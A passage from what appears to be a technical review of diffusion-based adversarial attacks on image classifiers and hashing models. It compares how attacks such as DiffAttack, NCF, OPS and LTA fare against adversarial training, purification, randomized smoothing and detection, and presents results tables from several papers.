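*SCOOTER* computed a version of FID with features from a newer network, DINOv2, and found that it ranked NCF best and AdvPP worst, the reverse of the human ranking. Unequal sample sizes weaken the paper's argument from this result, because NCF had about 2,700 successful images and AdvPP only 241. Across the six attacks, the score mostly follows the number of images, so the reversal may have little to do with how the images look.

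There is better evidence that FID and human judgement can diverge. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) found that FID did not reflect how realistic images from diffusion models looked to people. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) adds that improving individual images can make FID better or worse, depending on the reference photographs.

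Even a perfect FID score for a set of images would not show that any given image kept its meaning. Suppose an attack turns one tiger into a sofa, changing one feature of that image by 3 units. Over 1,000 images, the mean of that feature moves by 0.003. FID squares the difference between the means, so this part of the score rises by only 0.000009.

Comparing each image with its own original avoids that problem, but the result can still disagree with human judgement. In *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*, NCF's images had the highest CLIP similarity to their originals, at 0.87, but the annotators recognised the same item in only 19% of them, the lowest share of any attack.

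## How the attacks fare against defences

A defender can train a model on adversarial examples, clean each image before the model processes it, or try to detect and reject attacked images. Diffusion attacks get past many of these defences, but the best pixel attacks now do so more often.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the classifier's weights θ to solve

minimise over θ the average of [maximum of J(f_θ(x′), y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε]

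For each batch of training images, an attack such as PGD first searches for the pixel changes within the budget that raise the loss most. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those altered images.

The inner search in adversarial training covers only images within the perturbation budget. With ε = 8/255, a pixel of value 120 can take values from 112 to 128 during training. An unrestricted attack can change a whole wall from 120 to 150, and the training objective doesn't require the classifier to handle that change. Some robustness may carry over to larger changes, but Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2024) note in *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds* that adversarially trained models often resist mainly the attacks used to train them. AdvDiffuser, for example, reduced the accuracy of three such models to below 1% in white-box tests.

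In their November 2026 query-attack paper, Chen and colleagues test diffusion attacks on four adversarially trained Inception-family networks. The table gives mean residual accuracy in percent for these networks and for the paper's eleven ordinary classifiers.

| Attack | Four adversarially trained models | Eleven ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 89.4 |
| DiffAttack | 43.9 | 39.4 |
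| ACA | 35.4 | 38.6 |
| NatADiff | 34.5 | 34.3 |
| APA, skip gradient | 26.0 | 28.0 |
| APA, checkpointing | 16.5 | 17.7 |
| ZOsignSGD, up to 360 queries | 15.5 | 21.3 |
| ZOsignSGD, up to 720 queries | 9.6 | 12.1 |

The attacks do about as well on the adversarially trained models as on the ordinary ones. The two groups contain different architectures, so the differences between them do not measure the effect of the training alone, but an effective defence would have preserved much more accuracy. The query attack needs no adjustment for the defended models, because it estimates its gradient from their probabilities. Guidance towards the runner-up class lowered accuracy further, to 5.5%, though some of the resulting pictures may have changed class.

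The comparison includes no pixel attacks, but the 2023 DiffAttack paper by Chen and colleagues tested several on the same four models, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. Mean accuracy was 47.8% under DiffAttack, compared with 48.5% under the pixel attack PI-FGSM and 56.3% under another, MI-FGSM. Since PI-FGSM did almost as well as DiffAttack, these models, which date from 2018 or earlier, seem to be weak in general and not only against unrestricted changes.

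Adversarial training protected the model in *SCOOTER* against one unrestricted attack but not another. The diffusion attack by Zhang and colleagues fooled the model on only 8% of the photographs, but NCF fooled it on about 90%.

### Preprocessing the image

Preprocessing defences alter the input and leave the classifier unchanged. Random resizing and padding disrupts perturbations that depend on exact pixel positions. HGD (high-level representation guided denoiser) is a network trained to remove perturbations. Its loss compares the classifier's internal features for the denoised image with those for the original, unperturbed image, so it learns to remove the parts of the perturbation that affect classification. NRP (neural representation purifier) learns in a similar way but without labels.

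Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. It also offers a guarantee. If at least a share p of all noisy copies receive that label, and p is above one half, no perturbation shorter than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a perturbation is the square root of its summed squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the limit is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. DiffAttack's typical change of about 17/255, spread over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image, has a length of about 26. A pixel attack that changes every value by 16/255 has a length of about 24. The guarantee covers neither, so only experiments can show whether smoothing helps.

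In the 2023 tests, DiffAttack was the strongest of eight attacks against HGD and against random resizing and padding, reducing accuracy to 62.0% and 65.5% respectively. PI-FGSM and NCF were stronger against smoothing, reducing accuracy to 37.1% and 29.0%, compared with 52.8% for DiffAttack.

### Purification by a diffusion model

DiffPure, a defence from 2022, uses a diffusion model to remove adversarial perturbations from an image before passing it to the classifier. It adds noise up to a chosen step t, then runs the ordinary reverse steps back to 0. The noise should mask the perturbation, and the denoiser should restore a natural picture without it. The perturbation remains if t is too small, but the denoiser may change what the picture shows if t is too large.

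Diffusion models usually scale pixels from −1 to 1, so a perturbation budget of 16/255 becomes a change of about 0.125. By step 100, the noise schedule by Ho and colleagues has multiplied the image by 0.95, which shrinks the perturbation to 0.12, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.32 to each pixel. If the perturbation changes sign from one pixel to the next, the denoiser can hardly tell it from the noise and removes both.

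If the attack brightens every pixel in a 16 × 16 block by the same amount, the average change over the block's 256 pixels is still 0.12, but averaging reduces the noise to 0.32/16 = 0.02. The change is then six times as large as the noise, so the denoiser will probably keep it as part of the picture. Purification should therefore work well against fine noise and poorly against broad, smooth changes, whatever method produced them.

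Chen and colleagues expect DiffAttack's images to survive purification for a different reason. To fool the surrogate, the attack's changes already have to persist through one round of denoising. The argument is plausible but incomplete, because DiffAttack denoises an inverted latent deterministically, while DiffPure adds fresh random noise.

### The 2023 evidence on purification

Chen and colleagues used Inception-v3 both to make the images and to classify them after purification. The table gives accuracy in percent.

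| Attack | Before DiffPure | Points regained | After DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 13.9 | 13.9 | 27.8 |
| NCF | 17.4 | 14.8 | 32.2 |
| PI-FGSM | 0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 0 | 38.4 | 38.4 |
| S²I-FGSM | 0 | 47.0 | 47.0 |

The paper reports only how many points of accuracy the defences restore, and by that measure DiffAttack is the most robust attack. Final accuracy matters more to a defender, and it is lowest under PI-FGSM. The defences restore little accuracy against DiffAttack partly because it fooled Inception-v3 less often to begin with.

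The accuracy a defence restores is also a misleading measure for NRP. NRP restored only 2.3 points on DiffAttack's images and 5.9 on MI-FGSM's, but MI-FGSM remained the stronger attack because the classifier's final accuracy was 5.9% on its images and 16.2% on DiffAttack's.

The other results fit the calculation about smooth changes. NCF shifts the colour of whole regions, and PI-FGSM spreads excess changes over neighbouring pixels. Both survive DiffPure much better than MI-FGSM does, and neither uses a diffusion model.

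### The February 2026 benchmark

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues gives a broader comparison. All the images come from ResNet-50, and the figures are now success rates in percent, so higher values mean a stronger attack. "Adv. trained" is an adversarially trained model, and "Smoothing" is randomized smoothing.

| Attack | Seven undefended models | Adv. trained | HGD | Smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
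|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 19.6 | 39.7 | 5.9 | 26.2 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 34.3 | 40.6 | 17.9 | 27.4 | 58.5 | 13.3 |
| TIM | 31.1 | 41.7 | 25.4 | 32.5 | 56.6 | 32.3 |
| PI-FGSM | 38.7 | 42.1 | 35.3 | 35.0 | 60.1 | 38.3 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2 | 45.7 | 39.0 | 39.7 | 59.2 | 34.3 |
| MEF | 86.7 | 47.6 | 86.7 | 41.2 | 81.6 | 44.3 |
| OPS | 96.5 | 60.9 | 98.1 | 69.4 | 92.5 | 88.9 |

DiffAttack survives DiffPure far better than MI-FGSM, as it did in 2023, but PI-FGSM, MEF and OPS all survive it better than DiffAttack. OPS succeeds with 88.9% of its images, more than twice DiffAttack's rate. Images made without a diffusion model can therefore survive purification too.

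TIM, which blurs the gradient, gives the clearest evidence that smoothness helps against DiffPure. It succeeds more than twice as often as MI-FGSM under this defence, although it transfers slightly less well to undefended models. TIM still falls far short of OPS, so smoothness can't be the only factor. OPS averages its gradient over random changes to the image, which favours perturbations that still work after noise is added. This probably helps against DiffPure, which begins by adding noise, but the benchmark does not test this explanation.

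In the column for the adversarially trained model, I-FGSM's success rate is 39.7%, compared with only 19.6% against the undefended models. Most of those errors are probably ones the model also makes on unaltered photographs. DiffAttack adds about 6 points to I-FGSM's rate and OPS adds about 21, so adversarial training still limits both. The same applies to smoothing, where I-FGSM's rate is 26.2%.

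### Latent Transfer Attack under defences

*Latent Transfer Attack* tests its method, LTA, against the same kinds of defence. LTA changes the latent of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder but never runs the denoiser, so its results help show whether denoising during the attack is what lets an adversarial perturbation survive purification. The table gives success rates (%) under DiffPure. ILPD is the best of the six pixel attacks in every row.

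| Surrogate | ILPD | DiffAttack | LTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 29.4 | 35.5 | 63.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 41.6 | 44.8 | 73.1 |
| VGG-16 | 24.6 | 41.4 | 88.1 |

LTA survives purification much better than DiffAttack, although it does no denoising itself. The paper attributes this to LTA's broad, smooth changes, but these changes are also larger than DiffAttack's and exceed the nominal pixel budget.

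DiffAttack has an advantage over the pixel attacks in this test. Without a defence, the feature attack BFA transfers from ResNet-50 far better than DiffAttack, at 82.2% against 45.9%. Under DiffPure the ranking reverses, with BFA falling to 26.9% and DiffAttack only to 35.5%.

Averaged over all five defences, LTA succeeded 70.8% of the time with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 74.0% with ResNet-152 and 87.5% with VGG-16. The best competing averages were 47.9%, 53.5% and 53.2% respectively, the last from DiffAttack.

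The paper again leaves out OPS. The two sources report similar scores for the attacks they share, except under NRP, where the scores differ widely. Under DiffPure with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, for example, BFA scores 26.9% in one and 26.0% in the other, and DiffAttack scores 35.5% and 34.3%. OPS's 88.9% can therefore probably be compared with LTA's 63.9%. OPS also leads under HGD, smoothing and adversarial training, while staying within the pixel budget.

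### Attackers who know about the purifier

In all these purification tests, the attacker made the images without accounting for the defence. An attacker who knows that the target model uses DiffPure can attack the purifier and the classifier together as a single model.

Gradient-based attacks on a diffusion purifier are difficult because the gradient has to pass through many denoising steps and random noise changes it each time. Attackers can address the first problem by replacing the purifier's gradient with a simple approximation, such as the constant used in Diff-PGD, and the second by averaging over several random draws. Lorenz and colleagues describe an evaluation of defences that adapt their inputs or settings while in use, in which such methods reduced accuracy to as low as zero.

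A different 2023 paper, also called DiffAttack, is about attacking diffusion purification itself. It is unrelated to the latent attack by Chen and colleagues, so a result for "DiffAttack" against DiffPure can refer to either method.

DiffBreak, a 2025 evaluation, concluded that earlier studies had overestimated the robustness of diffusion purification because they used inaccurate gradients and tested only one random purification of each image. Measured robustness fell sharply when these problems were corrected. Taking a majority vote over several purified copies helped only partly.

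Testing a single purification is misleading because an attacker may be able to submit the same image repeatedly. An image that fools the classifier after 20% of purifications will usually fail a single test, but it has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent submissions.

DiffPure's good results against ordinary pixel attacks apply only to attackers who ignore the defence. Purification increases the computation an attack needs, but it does not reliably protect against attackers who plan for it.

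### Detecting attacked images

Lorenz and colleagues use a diffusion model to detect attacks instead of removing them. Their method uses DDIM inversion to take the image all the way to noise, denoises the result, and gives the reconstruction to a second classifier, which decides whether the original image was attacked. They train this classifier on reconstructions of attacked and unaltered images.

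Lorenz and colleagues detect attacked images by reconstructing images with a diffusion model. The model has learned only from natural images, so they expected its reconstructions of attacked images to contain characteristic errors. The reconstructions therefore do not have to be good. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the detector distinguished attacked from unaltered images well, and it could also distinguish between several types of attack.

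It is unclear how far this reasoning applies to images from diffusion attacks. These images have already passed through a denoiser, so a second pass might produce fewer of the errors that expose pixel noise. However, the method derives from a deepfake detector, and a diffusion attack may leave the same traces as any generated picture. A detector that relied on those traces could also flag harmless photographs edited with a diffusion model.

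False alarms also limit a detector's usefulness. In *SCOOTER*, GPT-4o caught about 89% of DiffAttack's images but failed to rate about 4% of real photographs as real. If a site received 10,000 pictures, ten of them made by DiffAttack, a detector with these error rates would catch about nine of the ten but could also flag about 420 real photographs. That might be acceptable if a person reviewed the flagged pictures, but not if the site rejected them automatically.

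### Adversarial training for hashing models

Hashing models have no class probabilities to defend, so adversarial training needs another target. Wang, Lin and Li (2023), in *CgAT*, give each training image a centre code, which they compute from matching and non-matching codes with much the same formula as SAAT. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. Change each image within a budget of 8/255 so that its hash code moves as far as possible from its centre code. This takes seven steps of PGD.
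2. Adjust the network to bring the altered image's code back to the centre code, while keeping the original hashing loss on the unaltered image.

The second step minimises

L = L_hash − λ · (1/K) · b · f(x′)

where L_hash is the hashing model's usual loss, b is the centre code, f(x′) is the network's output for the altered image and K is the number of bits. The codes change as the network learns, so CgAT keeps recomputing the centres. The weight λ sets the balance between robustness and ordinary search quality. At the standard setting of λ = 1, CgAT changed the MAP of DPSH models with 32-bit codes as follows. The attacks are untargeted, so a higher MAP means a better defence.

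| Dataset | Unaltered queries | SDHA attack | The paper's own attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLICKR-25K | 84.00 → 77.12 | 19.34 → 53.42 | 17.04 → 37.89 |
| NUS-WIDE | 82.20 → 72.05 | 17.82 → 64.22 | 9.93 → 54.36 |
| MS-COCO | 60.50 → 54.13 | 10.07 → 40.37 | 8.87 → 34.15 |

SDHA is an earlier attack that pushes a query's code away from the codes of relevant images. The paper's own attack is a harder test because it optimises the same objective as the training but takes 100 steps instead of seven. On FLICKR-25K, it leaves the defended model with about half its normal MAP. The defence clearly helps, but it lowers performance on ordinary searches by 6 to 10 points.

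SAAT, the defence by Yuan and colleagues, follows the same two steps and adds a loss term that keeps the network's outputs close to +1 or −1. Averaged over four code lengths, it raised MAP under SDHA by 25.4 points on FLICKR-25K, 38.7 on NUS-WIDE and 23.9 on MS-COCO. Under SAAT's own, stronger attack, the gains were 24.9, 38.3 and 21.2 points. Yuan and colleagues describe the drop in performance on unaltered queries as slight, but on NUS-WIDE with 32-bit codes, MAP on these queries fell from 77.5% to 60.5%.

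HUANG and DiffHash are targeted attacks, so SAAT's results against targeted attacks are more relevant to them. With 32-bit codes, the defence cut the t-MAP of SAAT's own targeted attack from 74.0% to 39.4% on NUS-WIDE and from 58.0% to 36.3% on MS-COCO, but only from 88.9% to 76.5% on FLICKR-25K. Without the t-MAP of unaltered queries, these numbers do not show how much of the attack's effect remains.

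The CgAT and SAAT papers don't test diffusion attacks, and both appeared before HUANG and DiffHash. Huang and Shen tested HUANG only against preprocessing defences. HUANG's nominal budget is 8/255, the same as in CgAT and SAAT training, so adversarial training might weaken it considerably. DiffHash sets no pixel limit, so its images can fall outside the range that either defence covers. A simple test would be to run both attacks on a hashing model trained with CgAT.
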